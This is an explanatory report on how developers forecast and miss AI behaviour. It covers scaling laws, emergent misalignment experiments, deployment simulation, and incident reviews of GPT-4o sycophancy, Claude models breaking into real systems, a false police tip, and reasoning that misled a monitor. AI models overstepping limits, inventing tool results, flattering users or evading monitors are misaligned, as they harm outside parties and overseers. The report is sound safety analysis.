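Lourie, Cho and colleagues think the main difficulty with small models is choosing hyperparameters, the settings that developers fix before training, such as how strongly each example changes the model. When they tried only 4 combinations for each model size, they saw no scaling law. With 64 they saw one, but it predicted larger models poorly. They needed 256 to get an accurate law. They also warn that small errors grow when researchers extrapolate a long way. Skill at tuning could therefore give some builders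 an advantage, though others can now read how much tuning is needed.

### Predicting particular abilities

Developers can't tell from a model's loss what the model can do, so OpenAI also tried to predict how often GPT-4 would solve the programming problems in the HumanEval test, using models trained with at most 1/1,000 as much computing power. It left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and registered its predictions before GPT-4's training finished. The predictions were mostly accurate, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

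OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities were still hard to predict. One example was performance on Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model can judge a bet by its odds even when the outcome was unlucky. Models had been doing worse on it as they got larger, but GPT-4 did very well.

Irregular trends in performance are common. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 (39%). On the others it jumped suddenly, rose and fell, got worse, or showed no clear trend. The details of a test also mattered. Two research groups used the same set of common-sense questions with different numbers of answer choices, and performance improved steadily for one group's models but rose and fell for the other's.

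Newer forecasting methods are more accurate. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that forecasts a model's accuracy from that model's results earlier in training. Across 66 tasks, its forecasts were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard scaling curve. The network learned only from publicly available models, and it also worked on model families it had not seen. An outsider would need the developer's training records to use this method on a private model.

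All these forecasts can miss the effects of later training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that developers can change a model's performance substantially after pretraining without more pretraining compute. Later training also affects how a model uses its abilities, sometimes in ways nobody expected.

### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported an experiment on GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models. They fine-tuned the finished model, meaning they trained it further, on 6,000 requests for Python code and responses to them. Each response contained code with a security flaw and did not warn the user.

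The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. It sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. On eight questions that Betley's group selected, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. The group called this emergent misalignment. Its members did not work for OpenAI and used a fine-tuning service that the company offers to customers.

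Before publishing, the group asked other researchers to rate how surprising they would find each result on a long list, which included the real results without identifying them. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising, especially the hostility to humans. Because they did not know which results were real, hindsight could not have influenced their ratings much. But the group did not ask for probabilities, so the survey gives only a rough idea of how unexpected the behaviour was.

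OpenAI's own researchers then got the same effect by training GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). When a user needed money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice. The effect also appeared when the researchers rewarded a different model for wrong answers without showing it any examples.

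Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character, including villains, from its pretraining text. Training it to give harmful answers makes it more likely to imitate a villain, so it also gives other answers a villain would give.

To test this, they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a model's internal activity into many simpler patterns. One pattern, which they named the "toxic persona", was most active when the model read quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening this pattern made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. This is good evidence that the pattern helps cause the behaviour, but the researchers found the pattern only after they knew which behaviour they were trying to explain.

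Later experiments found the effect across several kinds of training data and model families. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on medical, financial or sports data gave misaligned answers to 27% to 35% of unrelated prompts. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that training on insecure code reduced alignment in models from four families, including the more recent GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.5.

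Some newer results are harder to explain as the model imitating villains. *Position* (2026) reports misaligned answers after training on harmless data about people's preferences. Of the coherent answers, 5.9% were misaligned after training on a set of aesthetic preferences and 4.5% after training on a set of scatological ones, slightly more than the 4.0% another group had found after training a model on insecure code.

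Developers can also be wrong about whether they have fixed the problem. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated the misalignment by training the model on fewer than 200 examples of secure code. But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide the behaviour instead of removing it. When researchers mixed insecure code with harmless training data, models could seem fine on ordinary questions but give misaligned answers when the prompt looked like a programming task. On some questions, misalignment was worst when only part of the data was bad. Researchers now know about emergent misalignment, but they still can't reliably predict from the training data how a particular model will answer a particular question.

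### Estimating rare behaviour from small tests

Some behaviours are too rare to appear in tests, and the rule of three gives only an upper limit on how common they are. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, get more information from each test by estimating how close the model came to failing.

This is possible because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. A prompt that gets a harmless answer today might get a harmful one in 1 of every 10,000 attempts. Jones and colleagues call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. They can estimate it by asking for many answers, or calculate the chance of a specific answer directly from the model's output probabilities. Their method then works as follows:

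1. Estimate the elicitation probability of every prompt in a small test set.
2. Take the ten highest values.
3. Fit a trend to how the highest values grow as the number of prompts increases.
4. Extend the trend to the number of prompts expected after release.

If *p* is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in *n* exceeds, the trend is a straight line in the logarithm of *n*:

−ln(−ln *p*) = *u* + *v* × ln *n*

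The constants *u* and *v* come from the test data. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 1 in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has one of 1 in 10,000. The value of −ln *p* has then fallen by a third, and the formula implies that it will fall by a third again with every further tenfold increase:

| Number of prompts | −ln *p* | Elicitation probability of the worst prompt |
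|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (tested) | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | About 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | About 1 in 60 |

In this made-up example, a developer would probably see no harmful answers when trying each of the 1,000 prompts once. But it could still work out that some prompt among the next 100,000 would be fairly dangerous.

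Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst result from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of test size and deployment size, the figure was 72%. A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1 in 1,000 would count as accurate if the true value were 1 in 100. The method underestimated the danger in 34% of cases, while a simpler statistical method did so in 72%.

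Most of these tests measured the chance of one particular harmful sentence, which takes much less computation than measuring the chance of any harmful answer. In a smaller experiment with full answers, the researchers correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst prompt would succeed in more than half of attempts. They also had some success predicting models' answers to multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding being switched off, though a model may not act the way it answers.

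The method assumes that prompts after release will resemble the test prompts. People trying to misuse a model may instead keep changing their prompts until one works. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes another way to estimate rare harms, by altering a model's internal activity so it gives harmful answers more often and then correcting for the alteration. With either method, someone first has to decide which behaviour to look for.

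### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Developers usually test models on prompts that they have written or selected because they are difficult. Such tests can miss problems in everyday conversations, such as the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in 2025. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI instead estimate how often a new model will misbehave by replaying ordinary conversations that users had with an older one. Their method, deployment simulation, has four steps:

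1. Take a random sample of recent conversations, remove identifying information and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Use an automated auditor to search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Use another AI model to count how often each known kind occurs. This rate is the forecast.

After release, the researchers apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model, which shows how accurate the forecast was.

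The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers excluded business customers and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts may not apply to either.

The team tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven involved harmful content, such as hate or encouraging users to become emotionally dependent on the model. The other nine were mostly forms of deception, such as inventing the results of a web search.

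Forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective, so GPT-5.4 was the most demanding test. The researchers registered forecasts for it on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered their final forecasts on 20 April, after the release. According to the paper, nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the next day, so they could not have adjusted the forecasts to fit the results.

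### How accurate the forecasts were

The table gives some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, with rates per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | Real rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing or misstating tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
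| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating facts it has indicated are untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the web browser as a calculator | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The most impressive prediction is in the first row, where the model's rate of misreporting tool results more than tripled and the simulation predicted the new rate to within 5%. In the last two rows, the simulation predicted large falls, but the rates rose.

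The researchers compared deployment simulation with OpenAI's existing "challenging prompts" tests, which use prompts that have caused trouble before and cover nine of the harmful-content categories. When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the challenging prompts.

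These percentages represent 12 correct predictions out of 13 for the simulation and 7 out of 13 for the challenging prompts, pooled across three releases. Only four of the 13 predictions concerned GPT-5.4, and the simulation got all four right while the challenging prompts got two. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were for extremism, where they predicted no change because no model had failed any of those tests. Excluding extremism narrows the gap considerably, to 9 out of 10 against 7 out of 10.

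A developer also can't know before release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5, so it can't tell which predictions to trust this much. Across all 27 comparisons, including those where little changed, the simulation was right in 20 and the challenging prompts in 16.

The researchers had registered the hypothesis that deployment simulation would beat a forecast that each rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but on their chosen statistical measure it was no better overall (*p* = 0.66). It beat the no-change forecast where rates changed a lot but did worse where they changed little.

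Deployment simulation is most useful as a warning that something has changed. It was fairly accurate for the typical behaviour, with forecasts off by a median factor of 1.5 across the releases, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). If the real rate were 10 in 100,000, an error of that size would mean a forecast of about 15 or 7 in 100,000.

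The method can't measure behaviours that occur in fewer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. In a billion messages, a behaviour at that limit would still occur about 5,000 times. Rarer and more dangerous failures therefore need other tests, such as deliberate attempts to provoke them.

### New behaviours and the problem of tools

The researchers know of only one significant new form of misalignment that appeared in ChatGPT during the period they studied. GPT-5.1 sometimes opened its web browser to do arithmetic and then behaved as if it had searched for the answer, a behaviour they call calculator hacking. Their automated auditor found it when they later simulated GPT-5.1's release, so OpenAI could have discovered it in advance. However, this is a single success, and the behaviour was fairly common.

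For GPT-5.4, the auditor found no new kind of misalignment in about 700,000 real conversations. The team concluded that no new kind occurred in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies, assuming the auditor would notice any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times. They did not test this assumption for behaviours unlike those they already knew.

The developers' worst forecast was for calculator hacking, which was 21 times more common in GPT-5.4 than they had predicted. To find out why, they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. A perfectly realistic simulation should have reproduced the real rates, but for some behaviours this one didn't. Differences between the simulation and the real product caused most of the largest errors, while changes in what users asked mattered less. Without the differences between simulation and product, the largest error would have been a factor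 of about 2.5.

Tools are especially difficult to simulate. A model working as a programming agent may read files, run programs and send requests to other computers hundreds of times in one task. The files may have changed since the original conversation, and letting an untested model work on live systems would be dangerous.

The team's solution was to have another AI model invent the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to its programming agent. A third model, the judge, saw a real and a simulated version of each task and tried to pick the real one. At first it wrongly picked the simulation only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce, when the model inventing the responses could consult the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only network services. But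 both that model and the judge were based on GPT-5.4, so a more capable judge might still have noticed differences.

Replaying real conversations seems to make tests harder for models to recognise. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, but it recognised almost all of the traditional tests.

### How much private conversations help

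OpenAI has millions of recent conversations that outsiders can't see. To find out how much this access helps, the researchers repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators had offered people free access to ChatGPT models in return for permission to publish their chats. The researchers replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each new model.

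Forecasts based on recent private conversations were wrong by an average factor of 1.75, compared with 2.44 for forecasts based on WildChat, a public dataset. If the real rate were 20 in 100,000, a typical forecast might be 35 or 11 using the private data, and 49 or 8 using WildChat. The private data's advantage is modest, considering that WildChat was about two years old and many people now use AI differently.

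The reported averages understate the importance of the largest errors. For GPT-5.4, the ordinary average of the 20 published errors from private data is about 2.6. The geometric average, which gives less weight to extremes such as the 21-fold error, is about 1.75, so the reported figures are probably geometric averages. Assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would not change gives a geometric average error of about 1.8. An outsider who knew only GPT-5.2's 20 rates could therefore have predicted GPT-5.4's behaviour about as well, on average, as OpenAI did with its simulation.

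The public data also predicted some behaviours much less accurately than others. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) identifies six categories most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task. Errors in these categories were about 37 times larger than in the others. WildChat consists mostly of short chats without tools, so it gives models few opportunities to misbehave in these ways. OpenAI's advantage from its private records may grow as more people use AI as an agent.

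This comparison measures only the value of private conversations. OpenAI's researchers ran both versions, and both required access to a model before its release, which outsiders usually don't have. Outsiders also can't normally read a model's private reasoning, which helps graders recognise deception. When the researchers hid this reasoning in the WildChat test, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, though this could have been due to chance.

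Neither version used any knowledge of how OpenAI had designed its models. A government tester with the unreleased model, the same conversations and the same graders could have made the same forecasts. OpenAI's advantage came from its private records and early access to the model, so the results provide no evidence that designing a model helps developers predict its behaviour.

### Looking inside the model

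Interpretability researchers try to understand a model by studying its internal activity. If they succeed, a developer might be able to predict behaviour that has not yet appeared in any test.

Some evidence suggests that developers could notice misalignment before ordinary tests reveal it by monitoring a model's internal activity. Wang and colleagues trained copies of GPT-4o on different mixtures of good and bad examples and measured a pattern of internal activity they called a "toxic persona". The pattern became noticeably more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, although the model still gave no misaligned answers in their tests. Misaligned answers appeared when the share of bad examples reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

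However, the researchers already knew which behaviour they were looking for. Like the hERG test for drugs, this check can reveal a known danger early, but it may miss a new one. They also searched for suspicious patterns without using their misalignment tests, and the toxic persona was among the 100 patterns whose activity had increased most. Somebody would still have had to recognise which of the 100 mattered.

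More recently, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded a model's internal activity as it read a set of test questions before fine-tuning. They found that this activity could predict how well aligned the model's answers to those questions would be after narrow fine-tuning. If this works reliably, a developer could find out which questions are likely to get misaligned answers before paying for the training. But someone would probably first have to fine-tune and test other models to learn which internal activity predicts such answers.

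This kind of prediction would use information about the model's internal workings, unlike extending a trend or replaying conversations. But building a model doesn't by itself give developers this information. OpenAI had to train a separate tool to find the toxic persona in GPT-4o. Outsiders can do the same with models whose parameters are public, but they need the developer's permission for closed models such as GPT-4o.

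## AI behaviour that developers missed

Some AI developers have published accounts of behaviour they missed, including what their tests had shown and how they found the problem. OpenAI published one after an update made ChatGPT flatter its users. Anthropic published one after technical faults made its Claude models' answers worse in 2025, and another in 2026, after Claude models broke into real organisations' computers during security tests.

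These accounts can't show how often developers miss how their models behave. Unless a reporting law applies, a company chooses what to disclose. A company that searches its records and publishes the results can therefore look worse than one that never searches. The companies also wrote the accounts themselves, although many of the admissions are unflattering enough to be believable.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

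OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, every few months. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April 2025 update was meant to make better use of users' feedback, the chatbot's memory of its users and more recent data, but it made the model sycophantic instead. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, often through flattering or agreeable answers. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week that month, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

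OpenAI trains its updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them for qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

A new signal can change which answer wins even if the old signals stay the same. Suppose the old signals give an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. Without the ratings, training favours the honest answer. If the ratings count for 40% of the total, it favours the flattering one:

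Honest: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68

Flattering: 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.72

These numbers are made up, but OpenAI thinks something similar happened. In its early assessment, each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

In OpenAI's tests, the update generally scored well on standard sets of questions, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product, seemed to like it. But A/B tests rely partly on thumbs-up ratings, which the update had trained the model to earn. A flattering model should get good ratings whether or not its answers are good for people. Torcetrapib's effect on HDL cholesterol misled Pfizer in a similar way.

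None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy, although the company's published rules for its models discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI's researchers were also studying whether users became emotionally reliant on the model, but this work was not yet part of its release checks.

OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April without announcing it, because it expected the change to be subtle. Users soon complained publicly. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, which ChatGPT supplied. The model also encouraged some users' anger and urged them to act impulsively.

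By Sunday 27 April, three days after the rollout began, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal data that something was wrong. Its staff changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. They noticed the problem this quickly because it was common and easy to see. A harm that affected one conversation in 100,000, or that built up over months, would have taken much longer to notice.

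Afterwards, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and said it would block a release over behaviour problems even if the model's measurements looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and promised to announce even subtle changes.

### How far OpenAI discounted a warning

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company considered delaying the update, but launched it because users in the A/B test had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

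OpenAI discounted its testers' warning, but the warning was vague. No tester explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI has not said how often testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out well. If they often had, discounting their unease this time was more reasonable than it now looks.

OpenAI is easier to fault for not testing for sycophancy, because it already knew about the risk and was adding a reward that could make it worse. The FDA advises drug companies in a comparable situation to test for the specific problem they have reason to suspect. An outsider who knew about the new reward could have given OpenAI the same advice.

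OpenAI describes the testers as experienced model designers, and they noticed something that its formal tests had missed. They probably didn't need a designer's feel for the product to notice it. They had spent a lot of time talking to the new model, and ordinary users noticed the flattery within days without knowing anything about the model's design.

### Three faults in Claude in 2025

A model's behaviour can also change when nobody has retrained it. In August and early September 2025, three faults in the systems that run Claude made some of its answers worse. Anthropic's engineers had made what they thought were routine technical changes, which users were not supposed to notice. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains what went wrong:

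| Fault | Cause | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | The system sent some ordinary requests to servers set up for very long texts | Lower-quality answers |
| Corrupted output | A wrong setting on some servers made unlikely words too probable | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and errors in code |
| Faulty word choice | New code exposed a hidden error in the software that picks likely next words | Poorer choices of words |

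InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) notes that Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware. The three bugs affected different users at different times, so the complaints did not point to a single cause.

Anthropic normally checks such changes with standard tests, spot checks and a trial release to a small group. These did not reveal the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still gives an acceptable answer. The first fault also affected only 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 when it began on 5 August. Suppose a model normally gets 80% of test questions right, and a fault of that size ruins every answer it touches. The score would fall by only about 0.6 percentage points:

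0.8% × 80% = 0.64%

On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone typically moves the score by about twice as much:

√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 1.3%

The test would need about 16,000 questions for the fall to be twice the typical chance variation, even if the developer knew the normal score exactly.

On 29 August, a routine change in how the system shared out requests made the fault worse and much easier to detect. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. A good test could have revealed a problem this large, but only if it had been run on the same servers the public used. Anthropic later said it would run quality tests continuously on its live systems.

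Users noticed the drop in Claude's quality before Anthropic did. They began complaining in early August, but the company could not distinguish their first reports from the usual variation in feedback. It began investigating late in the month, when complaints became more frequent and persistent. Even then, engineers did not immediately connect a jump in complaints on 29 August with the change they had made that day. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that Anthropic admitted it had taken too long to notice the problems.

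Users could see the bad answers but not the cause. Some suspected Anthropic of deliberately lowering quality when demand was high, which it denied. The company had the server records, but its privacy rules limited which conversations its engineers could read, especially those that users had not reported. This made the records less useful, and the engineers learned where to look from users' complaints.

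The engineers had also seen an early sign of the third fault. In December 2024 they noticed that the system sometimes dropped the most likely next word, and they added a workaround. They removed it in August because they wrongly believed they had fixed the cause, and its removal exposed a deeper error. That error was hard to reproduce because it came and went with unrelated conditions, including whether debugging tools were switched on.

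The first fault lasted until 4 September, according to an Anthropic notice quoted by Willison (2025). The company's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that Anthropic had countermeasures in place for all three faults by 12 September.

A similar problem occurred the following spring. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained for six weeks before the company traced their complaints to three unrelated product changes. The underlying model had again not changed.

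### Break-ins during security tests in 2026

Anthropic's 2026 disclosures cover its models' behaviour in testing and internal use, not in public use. Before releasing a model, the company tests its ability to carry out cyberattacks. In one type of test, the model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic turns off the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards for these tests because the safeguards could hide what it can do.

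Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during exercises in an outside partner's test environment. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but the environment was connected to the internet by mistake.

Anthropic found the incidents by searching its own records. It first reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have had internet access, and on 30 July it disclosed three incidents. This search missed some relevant records, which staff found in August while preparing material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. These records contained a fourth incident, which had happened about seven months earlier, in January.

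The company then searched about 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. A Claude model reviewed those and flagged only the same four incidents as serious.

Anthropic's pre-release audits had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. The company had never tested its models on a security exercise that gave mixed signs of being real or simulated and had no permitted solution. It had seen milder versions of the same behaviour but underestimated how serious the results could be. It had described those milder versions in the safety reports it publishes with new models, so outsiders who read the reports had some warning too.

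The harmful behaviour was common, but only in conditions that rarely occurred. The first three incidents involved six of 141,006 test runs, or about 1 in 23,500. When Anthropic recreated the conditions of the worst incident in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5, the model involved, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The hay fever drug terfenadine was similarly dangerous mainly in combination with certain other medicines. More tests of the usual kind would have done little to reveal either problem.

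Outside testers found a related problem in Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of a British government test. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access.

Anthropic added tests based on the incidents, monitors that can block a model's actions, and stricter rules for partners that test unreleased models. It also gave METR access to its records and staff for an independent investigation. The newer models' lower rates are encouraging, but Anthropic is cautious about them because the models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

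### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

As Anthropic widened its search, it also found less serious misbehaviour. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reported that Claude models had exploited a software flaw, submitted forms they should not have and worked around restrictions on data and web access. The company called the real-world impact minimal.

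In the best-documented case, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). On 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a message suggesting that it might have information about one of them.

Anthropic had told the Claude model that sent Philadelphia police a false homicide tip not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) points out that these instructions did not rule out submitting forms. Anthropic attributes most of the cases in its report to "persistence", its term for working around a restriction when a task can't be completed as given. The gap in the instructions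 seems a simpler explanation for the false tip, though most people would know not to invent evidence about a murder without being told.

The site marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. This limited the harm, but it also meant the police did not notice the tip and could not complain. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip and another nine to notify the police.

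Rijo (2026) explains in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic had been reviewing records since July, but started with cybersecurity tests and looked for the most serious incidents first. That order was sensible, but a search for break-ins is unlikely to reveal a false statement in a web form. Rijo also points out that the October report omits the number of incidents Anthropic found and the number of records it checked, so outsiders can't work out how common such behaviour is.

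Anthropic shut down the automated process that had sent the tip and added a checking step for future tests. It also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its new monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. It began changing its training to make the behaviour less likely.

### How the episodes compare with the drug cases

The table treats the false tip separately because Anthropic found it later and it involved a different kind of task.

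| Episode | What the developer intended | What tests showed beforehand | Who noticed | Time to detection | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | A model that makes better use of feedback and memory | Good scores, though some testers were uneasy | Users, then OpenAI | About 3 days | Tests for sycophancy, and behaviour can block a release |
| Claude faults | Technical changes that users would not notice | No clear sign of a problem | Users, then Anthropic | About 3 weeks before an investigation began | Quality tests on live systems |
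| Break-ins | Attacks confined to a simulation | Milder forms of the same behaviour | Anthropic, searching its records | About 7 months for the January incident | New tests, monitors and rules for partners |
| False tip | Harmless example tasks on web pages | Not reported | Anthropic, searching its records | 72 days | No live internet access in internal evaluations |

Users complained about the two problems that affected the public, so the developers found these much sooner than the other two. Anthropic had to search for the other two itself, because nobody was using the models in those cases.

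The GPT-4o update fits the first of the four gaps found in drugs, which is that the target has other functions. OpenAI trained the model to earn users' approval, and people approve of flattery as well as good answers. The flattery was therefore much like an on-target drug effect, such as the heart attacks caused by rofecoxib.

The break-ins fit two of the other gaps. Anthropic's earlier tests differed from the conditions in which the models misbehaved, much as TeGenero's monkeys differed from its human volunteers. Those conditions were also rare, so ordinary testing was likely to miss them. None of the episodes is a clear off-target effect. The emergent misalignment that followed training on insecure code is a closer match.

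The Claude faults don't fit any of the four gaps, because Anthropic had tested the same model, and the problem lay in how the company delivered it. Drugs can also fail without any change to their design. In 2008, contaminated batches of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, caused severe allergic reactions in American patients. Drug makers test each batch before selling it, and quality tests on live AI systems serve a similar purpose.

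The break-ins and the false tip also affected people outside the tests. The organisations whose systems Claude entered had not agreed to take part, unlike the volunteers injured by TGN1412. Most drugs cannot affect outsiders in this way. The nearest equivalent is probably a live vaccine whose weakened virus spreads to other people.

Unlike a drug, a language model can explain what it is doing, and its explanation can mislead the people investigating it. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic largely accepted this and described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the model. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and said it should not have relied so heavily on the model's statements.

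Anthropic had changed its mind partly because of experiments in which researchers restarted the model partway through the incident and altered the evidence it saw. The model behaved almost the same when they made it clearer that the systems were real, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing.

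The same reasoning misled one of Anthropic's automated monitors. When Anthropic ran the monitor on the records of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, compared with about 50% when the written reasoning was removed. A model's reasoning can also help with detection, as it seemed to do in OpenAI's deployment simulations. In another of the break-ins, the monitor would probably have missed the incident if the model had not written about the harm it was causing.

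## Individual reports of harm and the statistics used to read them

Users' complaints alerted OpenAI and Anthropic to the two AI faults that reached the public. Drug regulators have depended for decades on complaints, which they call spontaneous reports. A spontaneous report describes a suspected harm and is sent in by a patient, clinician, user or company outside any planned study.

In 1968 the World Health Organization set up a programme through which countries share their reports, according to CIOMS's *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025). Its global database is VigiBase. American reports on drugs go to the FDA, which long kept them in a database called FAERS. In 2026 the agency began moving them, along with its reports on vaccines, medical devices, cosmetics and other products, into a new system called AEMS. The FDA puts the combined total at about 6 million reports a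 year.

Regulators now have other ways to find harms, such as searching health records, but these rarely provide the first clue. A review of more than 2,400 drug safety signals from 1986 to 2019 found that only 2.9% rested on epidemiological data, according to *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making*. Most of the epidemiological studies behind these signals followed up a suspicion from elsewhere, such as a trial or individual reports.

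### How a report reaches a regulator

Suppose a woman with type 2 diabetes starts taking a new tablet and, six weeks later, arrives in hospital vomiting and short of breath. If her doctor suspects the tablet and tells the manufacturer, its staff check for four things: an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected product and an adverse reaction. The company must prepare a report once it has all four, according to *“Artificial Intelligence” for Pharmacovigilance* (Ball and Dal Pan, 2022). Its staff also decide whether the reaction is serious and whether the drug's label already mentions it, and they ask the doctor for missing details.

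Beyond the minimum, a good report gives the dose, the dates of treatment, the batch number, the patient's other medicines, the test results and the outcome. Much of this goes into standard fields that a computer can sort. The doctor's account, called the narrative, is free text and often contains the most useful information, such as the order of events and the patient's medical history.

Doctors describe the same illness in different words, so regulators and companies translate each reaction into a term from a shared dictionary, MedDRA. Someone searching the database still has to choose the right terms, because a search for "acute kidney injury", for example, will miss reports filed under "subacute kidney injury", which has a separate entry.

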